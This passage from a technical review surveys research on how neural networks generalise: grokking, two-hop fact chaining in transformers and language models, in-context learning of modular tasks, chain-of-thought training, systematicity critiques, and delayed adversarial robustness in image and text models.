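|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the enlarged data | 100% | 96% | 93% | 7% |
| Same network without enlargement | not reported | 59% | not reported | 3% |

The accuracy of "up to 95-100%" in the abstract is for the comparisons. These were yes-or-no questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, so guessing gets about half right. For chains, real facts gave the same result as invented ones, with a higher ratio leading to success in distribution but very little out of distribution. The figures are the best of three runs, which the researchers say differed by one or two points.

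Another proposal addresses the mismatch between Maria as a result and Maria as an input. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added examples in which the network reads "Maria" and must answer "Maria". In this work the training set, including these identity bridges, contained no chains. In the simplest case, with one relation for each step, GPT-2-style networks then answered nearly all chains correctly.

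They did so by a shortcut, which Lin and colleagues traced in a simplified network that adds up one list of scores per input symbol. Training on "Maria" raises Maria's score for herself, and training on "Maria, birthplace" raises her score for Turin. "Anna, mother" raises Anna's score for Maria. Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which symbols share structure, so Anna's scores also pick up a preference for Turin. The relations only select the type of answer, with "birthplace" favouring cities. When the network adds the scores for "Anna, mother, birthplace", Turin scores highest, although the network never looks up Maria. Lin and colleagues prove that in this simplified network the correct answer scores highest with identity bridges but not without them.

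The shortcut weakens as the facts become more varied. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-step relations from one to nine, so that each person could lead to nine different answers, accuracy fell steadily in the simplified network, GPT-2 and three more modern designs. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the lost accuracy. They also moved the network's internal representation of "Anna, mother" closer to that of "Maria", which suggests something more like a real second step.

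*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity bridges are necessary for two-step answers in another simplified model. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks gave two-step answers without them, so they are not necessary in every architecture. Identity bridges were also not sufficient when Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, adapted the method to a graph with 20 relations, any of which could occur in either step. Without chains in training, accuracy was zero even on chains of ordinary facts.

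Venuto and Venuto's own fix changes the position of the relation in single facts. In a chain such as "Anna, mother, birthplace", the network looks up the second fact at the third position, but a single fact such as "Maria, birthplace" ends at the second. They therefore also trained the network on every single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Maria, birthplace", which puts the relation in the third position. The training chains stayed the same and still included no isolated facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer without shared layers then learned to chain isolated facts, late in training but completely.

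Removing parts of this training set showed what the repair needs:

- With only the isolated facts in the new format, OOD accuracy did not rise. The chained facts had to appear in it too.
- With the new format for all chained facts but only some isolated ones, OOD accuracy rose part of the way.
- With the new format and no chains, the network failed on both tests.

The researchers hypothesize that the chained facts connect the new format to the chains, which then helps the isolated facts. Their evidence, accuracy curves, can't show where the network stores the facts or whether it goes through the bridge entity. The graph was also small, with 200 entities and 20 relations, which leaves about 200 chains of isolated facts to test. On the graph with 2,000 entities, OOD accuracy rose later and did not reach 100% in the time available, and the partial version of the repair failed completely.

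The result still corrects a common reading of the earlier work. He and colleagues wrote that ordinary transformers appear unable to generalise in this way even with extensive training. An ordinary transformer did generalise this way on the small graph, once its training data showed each fact in the place where a chain would need it. Someone who already knows how the task works supplies this information, as with the position labels for long addition.

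### What language models do with two facts

Large language models face a similar problem with facts learned from text. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), as Venuto and Venuto report, Biran and colleagues found that language models identify the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in early layers but attempt the second step only later. When the researchers copied a hidden representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, the models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had failed. For those questions, the second fact was evidently stored in layers that the computation had already passed.

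Success on real questions is harder to interpret, because the answer may have appeared in the model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing facts. They fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 fictional trios, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For 450 trios, the training data also included the two-step question, while for the other 243 it had only the two single facts, each in 30 wordings.

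The models recalled the single facts, and they could combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer the two-step questions for the 243 trios directly, accuracy was at chance. The researchers tried two repairs on Llama 3 8B:

- They trained the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, so that the second lookup would come after the first. If order were the only obstacle, about half the questions should have worked even without this step, because random placement gets the order right half the time. Accuracy stayed near chance.
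- They added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Layer-by-layer training failed, which suggests that a copy of the second fact in the upper layers is not enough. Those layers learned the fact from a question that named the spouse, but in a two-step question they receive a spouse that the model has computed. Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that this mismatch caused the failure, which is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found in small networks. The training data also contained only one two-step question for every two single facts, far below the ratios at which Wang and colleagues' networks generalised.

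Accuracy rose above chance when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. Neither result requires the model to chain stored facts. When the facts share a document, the model can link the first person's name directly to the birthplace, and when they are in the prompt, it does not have to recall them.

Lin and colleagues looked for such direct links in language models fine-tuned on real single facts. They used prompts that omit the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which leaves out the novel's author. After fine-tuning, the models gave the author's birthplace a higher probability even for this nonsensical prompt, and the rise was clear for questions they had learned to answer correctly. Balesni and colleagues report that an analysis of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku found both real two-step circuits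 and shortcuts of this kind.

The clearest evidence that a language model can chain two separately learned facts comes from Balesni and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on new facts linking fictional people to real things, for instance that a certain person's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that combined a new fact with a real one, such as who created that person's favourite programming language. The model could not have read the answers anywhere. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions directly, roughly a third of the rate expected from perfect chaining.

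Balesni and colleagues called this result surprising and left it unexplained. They say chaining works as long as one of the two facts comes from pretraining, the model's original training on large amounts of text. But in all 17 of their datasets the new fact came first and the familiar one second, so they did not test the reverse order. The small networks studied by He and colleagues succeeded when the new fact came first and failed when it came second.

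## From trained tasks to new tasks

Nanda and colleagues' network can only add modulo 113. A network could instead infer the operation from solved examples in its input, as language models do when a prompt contains a few worked cases. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay fixed, so whatever the network learns about the task comes from the examples. Researchers can then test the network on new tasks while keeping the numbers and their positions familiar.

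### Inferring a rule from solved examples

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. Each pair of coefficients (a, b) defines one of 841 tasks. An input is a row of up to 32 examples, each consisting of x, y and the answer z, and the network has to predict every z without seeing a or b. The researchers held out some of the tasks for testing, along with some of the pairs (x, y), so a network could fail on new tasks, new pairs or both. They counted 75% accuracy as success and found four outcomes.

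| Outcome | Trained task, new pairs | New task, trained pairs | New task, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | fails | fails | fails |
| In-distribution generalisation | succeeds | fails | fails |
| OOD memorisation | fails | succeeds | fails |
| OOD generalisation | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The number of training tasks mostly decided which outcome occurred. A network with six transformer blocks (a block is a layer of attention followed by a layer of neurons) solved new tasks once training included about 256 tasks, or 30% of the possible tasks. Larger moduli required more tasks. Accuracy on the trained tasks fell as accuracy on new ones rose, which the researchers interpret as a change of method. With few tasks, the network can store them all and use the examples to pick one, but when there are too many to store, it has to work out the answer from the examples.

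Suppose the modulus is 7 and the hidden task is 2x + 3y. The input contains two solved examples, (1, 2) → 1 and (3, 1) → 2, followed by another pair to solve.

- Looking up the task. Only 2x + 3y fits both examples. If that task was missing from training, a stored list has no entry for it.
- Ratio matching. The pair (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), so its answer is twice 1, which is 2. This works without knowing the coefficients, but it fails on (4, 3), which is not a multiple of either example.
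- Modular regression. The pair (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so its answer is 1 + 2 = 3. Multiples of these two examples can be added to make any of the 49 pairs.

A network needed at least two blocks to solve new tasks, and the two-block network relied on ratio matching however many examples it had. The four-block network also matched ratios when it had only one or two examples, but with about ten it combined them through modular regression and was nearly always right. With modulus 29 there are 30 possible ratios, so 31 random examples include the ratio needed for the next pair only about 65% of the time. In principle, two examples are almost always enough for modular regression.

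The evidence for these methods comes partly from which pairs the networks got right and partly from their internals. Both methods involve multiplication, and one attention head arranged numbers on circles in an order suited to multiplying them. Every non-zero number modulo 29 is a power of 27, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 28. For example, the exponents of 2 and 3 are 15 and 19, which add up to 34, or 6 modulo 28. Raising 27 to the power 6 gives 6 modulo 29, the product of 2 and 3. Networks trained on too few tasks had much less regular arrangements.

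The new tasks had the same form, modulus and symbols as the training tasks. In effect, the researchers held out cells of a 29 × 29 table of tasks, as Power and colleagues held out cells of a table of sums. The researchers did not test a quadratic rule or another modulus. For training, they chose tasks in sets of four that shared coefficients and gave every task equal space in each batch of data. The networks did not learn without the balanced batches.

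### Accuracy that fades with more training

The six-block network trained on 256 tasks learned to solve new tasks, then lost much of that ability within 200,000 steps. He, Doshi and colleagues attribute this to competition between a generalising circuit, which dominates at first, and a memorising circuit, which later takes over.

This is a problem for the idea that longer training yields a more general rule. Grokking encourages that idea, and so do the looped networks of Kohli and colleagues, which learned to chain isolated facts only late in training. Here, stopping training early would have produced a more general network than continuing. Varma and colleagues' ungrokked networks also lost a rule, but only after the researchers reduced the training set, whereas here it stayed the same.

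Circuit efficiency might explain why the model loses the general method. If a list of 256 tasks needs smaller weights than that method, weight decay would eventually favour the list. He, Doshi and colleagues did not compare the weights the two circuits need, so this explanation is a guess.

The effect did not appear with 512 tasks. Accuracy could also fade in four-block networks, but training on more tasks or more pairs prevented this. The fading therefore seems to happen near the point where the network has barely enough tasks to generalise. An experimenter who sees only the training data can't tell when to stop, because that requires testing on new tasks throughout training, which amounts to knowing the shift in advance. The charts of the four outcomes also use the best of three random starts with early stopping, so they show peak performance, which may be better than final performance.

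### Moving to another modulus

A network that has grokked arithmetic with one modulus can make it easier to train another network on a different modulus. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher network's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113 after training on 35% of the table. The student trained on part of the table for modulus 107.

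With ordinary training on 20% of the new table, the model did not generalise in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. With distillation, accuracy on the held-out cells rose quickly in both cases, though weight decay improved the final result. Distillation also sped up learning when the student had enough data to generalise without it.

The student could not copy the teacher's answers, because the teacher added modulo 113 and the student modulo 107. For 40 + 50, both moduli give 90, but for 60 + 50 the teacher's answer is 110 and the student's correct answer is 3. The two moduli agree on only about half of the student's table. Singh and colleagues took the teacher's probabilities at the operation sign, before the answer position, to transfer something about addition in general. Their accuracy curves don't show what transferred to the student. It can't have been the teacher's exact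 circles, because 113 evenly spaced numbers don't fit a modulus of 107.

The researchers also continued training the teacher on the new modulus. It learned the new table quickly but forgot the old one almost at once. With distillation, it kept near-perfect accuracy on the old modulus while learning the new one. A larger network trained on both tables from scratch failed when the data for either was too scarce, but it learned both when the researchers distilled two grokked networks into it.

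These results are about transfer, which is a weaker property than OOD accuracy. The student always trained on some cells of the new table and was tested on other cells of the same table. Learning a rule for one modulus reduced the data needed for the next, but the student still needed some.

### Training on data that changes

When the training data changes, a network can forget what it learned earlier. It can also have the opposite problem, known as primacy bias, in which it relies too heavily on what it learned first and generalises worse on later data than a network that starts from random weights. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that grokking and recovery from primacy bias depend on the same process, in which a network substantially changes its internal representation of the inputs.

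Lyle and colleagues control the effective learning rate, roughly the size of each weight update relative to the size of the weights. If the weights grow while the updates don't, training changes the network less and less. They first tested this on addition modulo 117, with 20% of the table for training. When they regularly rescaled the weights to their original size, the network generalised quickly and consistently. Without rescaling, it needed strong weight decay to do the same. They also trained networks for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 made the networks grok, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

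That result casts doubt on Singh and colleagues' threshold. They called generalisation "impossible" with 25% or less of the table, which is about 2,860 pairs for modulus 107. Lyle and colleagues' networks generalised from about 2,740 pairs without a teacher, though they trained for up to a million steps. The minimum amount of data therefore seems to depend on the learning rate and the length of training, and a teacher may partly substitute for both.

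A high effective learning rate was not always enough for generalisation. After the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, the networks with rescaled weights did not generalise until weight decay also shrank the normalisation's scaling factors.

The second test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Networks trained for 70 passes on 10%, 50% or all of the images, then for another 70 on the full set. Starting with a small set usually lowers the final accuracy. When the researchers kept the weights at a constant size and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, the final accuracy was the same for all three starting sets. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, where the data changes as the player improves, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in several games but made training unstable in others.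 Raising it only early in training worked better.

The shared remedy makes a shared cause plausible but does not establish it. The photograph experiment also tests only a mild shift, because the later images come from the same collection as the earlier ones. In every case, the network trained on the new data before the test, so the experiments measure how well it adapts to a shift. A rule it had already learned could still fail on the new data before that training.

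### Writing out the steps

Scratchpads helped networks with longer arithmetic, and training on written steps (a chain of thought) may also prepare them for other unfamiliar problems. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used three artificial tasks to compare training on steps with training on answers alone.

The first task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest run of rising numbers that remains after deleting others. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 the answer is 3, as in 1, 2, 5. A step-by-step solution goes through the list, records the length of the longest rising run that ends at each number, here 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and takes the largest. The same step works for lists of any length. The second task is to count the ways to reach a position in steps of one, two or three places when some places are forbidden. In the third, the network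 recovers equations from observed values and uses them to calculate new values.

The researchers trained six-layer transformers from scratch for the first two tasks and fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, for the third. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The equation task has two versions, each with a different change in the number of variables and equations.

| Task | Answers only, in-distribution | Answers only, OOD | With steps, in-distribution | With steps, OOD |
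|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Counting paths | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Equations, first version | 39 | 2 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Equations, second version | 49 | 12.6 | 95 | 90.5 |

The abstract describes the in-distribution accuracy of answer-only training as near-perfect, but in this table only one task reaches that level. With up to 10 million examples, in-distribution accuracy also became near-perfect on path counting. Accuracy on the OOD tests stayed at about 30%, so more data of the same kind did not fix the OOD failures.

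In the first two tasks, the test problems were between the training problems in length. The researchers trained networks on subsequence problems of length 4 and 16 and tested them on length 10. For path counting, they trained on lengths 20 and 40 and tested on 30. The networks trained only on answers failed at the middle length, even though they had mastered both training lengths. They may have learned a separate, unconnected method for each training length.

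OOD accuracy was also lower when the researchers randomly deleted steps from the training solutions, leaving only 30–50% of them instead of 70–100%. When each step no longer repeated the relevant conditions, OOD accuracy on the first equation task fell from 94.7% to 12.6%. The researchers explain that written steps turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. The comparison between networks trained with and without steps is conservative, because those trained with steps also had to get intermediate results right. These tests don't show whether written steps help with problems larger than any in training.

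Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested that harder case. Their task is a network of calculations modulo 23, in which some variables have given values and the others are computed from them by addition, subtraction or multiplication. For example, if u = 20 and v = 2, then w = u + v = 22, and w × 8 = 176, which is 15 modulo 23. An answer counts as correct only if every variable is right. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128.

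Standard transformers trained on written solutions did well at the training sizes and somewhat beyond, but their accuracy then dropped quickly. The researchers changed four things:

- The network applies the same layers repeatedly, and larger problems get more repetitions.
- Training checks the internal state against the steps of a known procedure, instead of checking only the final answer.
- The internal state has to take one of a fixed set of discrete forms, which stops small deviations from building up over many repetitions.
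- The network learns to correct errors from earlier repetitions.

They report perfect accuracy on problems several times larger than those in training. The first change resembles Kohli and colleagues' loops, but here the number of loops grows with the problem. The task also avoids an obstacle that stopped the modular addition networks, because every problem draws its variable names at random from the same 128, so even the small training problems cover all the names the large ones use. As with the position labels for long addition, people who already knew the procedure supplied it, so the result does not show that the network would discover the procedure from answers.

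### Colour words and rules of the wrong length

Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated a version of this problem before large neural networks existed. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", a property of thought they called systematicity. They argued that neural networks don't explain why these abilities go together. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have met this challenge.

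Their method trains a transformer on many small invented languages, a form of meta-learning (learning how to learn new tasks). Some words stand for coloured discs, and others change the discs around them, for instance by repeating a colour three times. Each input contains example phrases with their meanings and a phrase to translate. As in the modular tasks of He, Doshi and colleagues, the network must infer the rules from the examples without changing its weights. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, so the network must combine it with other words for the first time in its answer.

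Two groups of critics dispute the claim. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports that the trained network still fails to combine words reliably in several examples. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) ran three tests on the version that Lake and Baroni had described as "perfectly systematic".

They first generated 100 new phrases in the original test language and tried every assignment of words to colours for each. The network got 51 phrases right under all assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none. One of the harder phrases was "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the held-out colour. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "after" puts the part that follows it first. The answer is therefore three blues, then red, blue, red. The network gave this answer in 46% of cases, although it had succeeded on the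 closely related "blue surround blue after blue thrice". The share rises to 70% if a different grouping of the words also counts as correct.

Accuracy also depended on which colour was held out, though this should not matter. The network got this phrase right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

In the third test, Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. Every rule in training had produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to leave it as a single disc. Outside the training range, it even failed to copy an answer that was already among its examples. Within the range, accuracy fell as the outputs got longer, but longer outputs were also rarer in training. A new network trained without rules of length four could not reliably handle that length, even though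 it had learned shorter and longer rules. Wang, Huang and colleagues' answer-only networks similarly failed at intermediate lengths.

Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even good behaviour would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why the abilities always occur together. The failures don't depend on that philosophical point, and they are more relevant to whether a learned rule still works after a distribution shift. The critics strongly suspect that people would do better, particularly on the omitted length, but nobody has tested people on the new phrases or rule lengths. Lake and Baroni's comparison with human learners covered only their original test phrases.

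According to the critique, Lake suggested privately that the failures might come from the fixed order of the examples. Shuffling them raised accuracy on the difficult phrase from 46% to 64%. The critics see this as another sign of fragility, since the order doesn't affect what the words mean. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply.

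## Resistance to small perturbations that arrives late in training

Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests used visibly new rules and phrases. An experimenter can also alter an input only slightly, in whatever way does the most harm. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way so that a network gets it wrong. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still gets right when an attacker may change each one by up to a limit, ε. For images, ε usually limits the change to each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 allows a change of about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

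Such small changes can change a classifier's answer because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and answers "seven" if the total is positive. If an image scores 2, an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 2.4, and the answer changes. Moving each pixel by 0.03 in a random direction would typically shift the score by less than 0.1.

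### Robustness after accuracy has levelled off

Networks can become much harder to attack long after their ordinary accuracy has stopped improving. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, call this delayed robustness. After every training update, they attacked the network with new adversarial examples made from the test set. Their method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the network's error and keeps the total change within ε. They used a step size of 0.0156 and six values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20, taking 100 steps on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 10 on the other datasets.

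An 18-layer image network (ResNet18) trained on CIFAR-10 photographs began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 updates. After 200,000, its accuracy under attack almost matched its ordinary accuracy. A simple network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on only 1,000 digits, also began to resist attacks after about 10,000 updates. Late robustness also appeared in smaller image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on the larger photographs of Imagenette, and in a 12-layer GPT-style transformer that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text.

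On the photographs, the attack's ten steps of 0.0156 total only 0.156, so it could not reach the limits of ε = 0.16 or 0.20 unless it started from an already altered image, which makes the results for the largest perturbations less certain. The researchers also saw robustness rise late against AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks.

The "always" in the title is too strong. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of training examples, removed or greatly delayed the late rise in robustness. Humayun and colleagues left it out of all their main experiments, although they note that nearly all modern high-performing networks use it. The title also uses "grok" loosely, since in most of the photograph experiments ordinary test accuracy rose early and only adversarial accuracy rose late. That is compatible with the judgement in *Not All Explanations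 for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

### Where the linear regions go

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by the network's geometry. In many networks, including Nanda and colleagues', a neuron outputs zero while its weighted input is negative, so it has a boundary where it switches on. Together, these boundaries divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function, like the classifier of sevens above.

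Local complexity measures how many boundaries pass close to an input. The researchers choose 25 random directions at right angles to each other and step a small distance r (usually 0.005) forwards and backwards along each, which gives 50 points around the input. They then count the neurons that are on at some of these points and off at others. For example, with the input (1, 1), two directions and r = 0.1, the points could be (1.1, 1), (0.9, 1), (1, 1.1) and (1, 0.9). A neuron that computes x + y − 2.05 is counted because it gives 0.05 at two of the points and −0.15 at the other two, while one that computes x − y − 0.5 is not counted because it is negative at all four.

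The average local complexity around data points goes through three phases:

- First descent. It falls soon after training starts, though not when the initial weights are very large.
- Ascent. It rises, generally until the network has fitted its training examples.
- Region migration. It falls again as the boundaries move away from the training and test points.

Local complexity also fell around random points during region migration, so the researchers computed the exact region boundaries on flat slices through the input space to find where they were now concentrated. They had gathered at the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes between classes. In one network trained on digits, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

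The researchers argue that this arrangement suits classification. The network's output has to change sharply between classes and hardly at all elsewhere, so the network needs many small regions at the decision boundary and a few large ones around the data. The researchers do not know why the boundaries first gather around the data or why they move away so late, and they have no theory that predicts the three phases. Batch normalisation is consistent with their account, because it keeps neuron boundaries close to the training data.

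Large regions are not enough for robustness. The classifier of sevens has no internal boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet a change of 0.03 per pixel makes it fail. The slopes within a region also have to be small compared with the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. Region migration came before every late rise in robustness that the researchers observed, so it is a useful early sign, but how much of the robustness it causes remains unclear.

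Robustness appeared earlier in training with larger networks, larger batches and more training data, while more randomly labelled digits delayed region migration. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on MNIST, although weight decay often helps networks generalise on modular addition. Late robustness and late generalisation may therefore have partly different causes.

### Massive activations and the size of ε

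Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that region migration is caused by massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A neuron with weights w and offset b switches on at the boundary where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x to that boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the point (1, −0.5) is 0.2 from the boundary. If the point's first value grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough value keeps a point away from every neuron's boundary, provided that each neuron's weight on that value is large enough. The proof covers simple layered networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, but not attention or normalisation layers.

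In their experiments, massive activations, the drop in local complexity and adversarial accuracy grew or shrank together in several kinds of network. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, mostly at a much smaller ε than Humayun and colleagues had used.

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Humayun and colleagues, digits and photographs | Pixels | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Humayun and colleagues, Shakespeare | Token embeddings | 0.03 |
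| Fahradyan and colleagues, digits | Pixels | 0.03 |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, photographs | Pixels | 0.0025 |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, Shakespeare | Token embeddings | 0.01 |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, Pythia 160M | Token embeddings | 0.001 |

Pixel values can be compared if the images use the same scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0025 is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and a twelfth of 0.03, the smallest change that Humayun and colleagues allowed. Late robustness at 0.0025 is a much weaker result than at 0.03.

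For text, ε limits how much each entry of the embeddings can change, but each network learns its own scale for those entries. A change of 0.01 is large if typical entries are 0.02 and negligible if they are 1, so the ε for Shakespeare can't be compared with the ε for Pythia, or with one for pixel values. If the entries grow during training, an attack with a fixed ε also becomes weaker, which could account for part of any rise in robustness. The altered embeddings usually match no real character or word, so this attack usually can't be carried out by typing.

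Pythia 160M is a small language model trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. To test whether massive activations matter, the researchers set the largest ones to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the percentage of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether right or wrong.

| Network | Condition | Ordinary accuracy | Consistency under attack |
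|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Unchanged | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | 4 largest zeroed | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| | 4 random zeroed | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Shakespeare GPT | Unchanged | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| | 4 largest zeroed | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | 4 random zeroed | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | Unchanged | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| | 6 largest zeroed | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| | 6 random zeroed | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Local complexity rose in all three networks when the largest activations were zeroed, as the theory predicts. But zeroing them also cut ordinary accuracy, to less than half in the Shakespeare network, so some of the lost consistency may come from general damage. The unchanged Pythia model kept only one prediction in fifteen under attack, so it is hard to call it robust. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, robustness emerged relatively early in training, without the long delay seen in networks trained on images. Fahradyan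 and colleagues suggest that the much larger training set makes robustness emerge sooner.

### Late generalisation on handwritten digits

Ordinary grokking also occurs on unaltered images, but usually requires a special set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it on MNIST by training on only 1,000 digits and starting from enlarged weights. When Humayun and colleagues also enlarged the initial weights, multiplying them by eight, ordinary and adversarial accuracy both rose late, and robustness increased in waves.

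Robustness and generalisation are still separable in this setting. *GrokAlign* (2025) introduces a training method that aligns the network's slopes with the training data. In the cross-entropy version of Liu and colleagues' set-up, this method reached 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps than ordinary training. Training on adversarial examples did not speed up generalisation.

Carvalho and colleagues used the same digits to test their idea that late generalisation comes from a mismatch between training and test data. They trained a ResNet to classify digits, then grouped the images of each digit by how the network represented them internally. One group of sevens might have a bar across the stem. They then sampled the groups unevenly, so the training set contained the same ten digits as the test set but a different mix of ways of writing them. The researchers state that the experiment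 supports their results on artificial clouds of points. But the main text gives no accuracy figures for the digits, so the evidence for their claim comes from the artificial data.

### Nearby inputs and new kinds of input

Adversarial accuracy measures whether a network's answer is stable in a small neighbourhood of inputs it already handles. Adversarial examples are out-of-distribution, because an attacker generates them differently from the training images, but each lies within ε of an ordinary test image. Most of the shifts in the earlier cases lead far outside any such neighbourhood, so delayed robustness does not show that long training makes a learned rule hold under distribution shift in general.

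Moving a handwritten digit a few pixels to the right turns some pixels from black to white. That is a change of 1.0, five times the largest ε (0.20) that Humayun and colleagues used. A network could therefore give the right answer for every change up to 0.20 and still fail on the moved digit. Similarly, making a modular addition network insensitive to small changes in its embeddings would not give it an embedding for a number it had never seen.

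Robustness does not always arrive late in training, even to changes that leave the subject of a photograph recognisable. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied noise, blur and altered contrast, which occur naturally and are not chosen to mislead a network. Early in training, the first layers of a ResNet represented clean and corrupted versions of an image similarly, but the similarity then declined. Freezing those layers early raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from 39.2% to 42.5%, and returning them to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%. These results do not show that the whole network was more robust early on, but they do show that continued training can remove a useful kind of robustness from the first layers.

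Fitting the training data exactly can also make a model easier to attack. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove this for regression, where the answer is a number and the training answers contain random errors. A model that fits every example exactly also fits those errors. Suppose the true answer is 0 everywhere, but the training answer at x = 0.50 is 0.7. A model can fit that point with a narrow spike and still be right almost everywhere else. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.05 can then shift x = 0.48 to 0.50, where the model outputs 0.7.

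Their formula gives the lowest worst-case error that any exactly fitting method can achieve, up to constant factors, when an attacker can move an input by r and few training points lie within reach:

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + n·r^d.

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and β the smoothness of the true function. The first term is the effect of the attack on the true function, the second is ordinary learning error, and the third is the extra error from fitting measurement errors exactly. For β = 2, d = 1 and r = 0.001, raising n from 30 to 300 lowers the second term from 0.066 to 0.010 but raises the third from 0.03 to 0.3. More data can make a model that fits its training data exactly less robust, because an attacker is more likely to find a badly measured point nearby. Models that miss the training answers by enough avoid this extra error.

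Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the network's ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under attacks with r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042.

This is consistent with the results on images. The third term comes entirely from errors in the training answers, which are rare in image labels and absent from a modular addition table. A classifier also needs only the right class, not an exact number. With noisy measurements, however, stopping early gave a more robust network than continuing to train.

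## Delayed generalisation while a large language model is pre-trained

Power and colleagues trained their networks on the same few thousand equations many times, so they could tell when a network had fitted them and which equations it had never seen. During pre-training, a large language model instead reads a huge collection of text, usually about once, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It never fits the whole collection, and there is no table with held-out cells. Anyone looking for grokking in pre-training therefore has to decide what counts as fitting the data and what counts as generalising, and the result depends heavily on those choices.

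### Two earlier attempts

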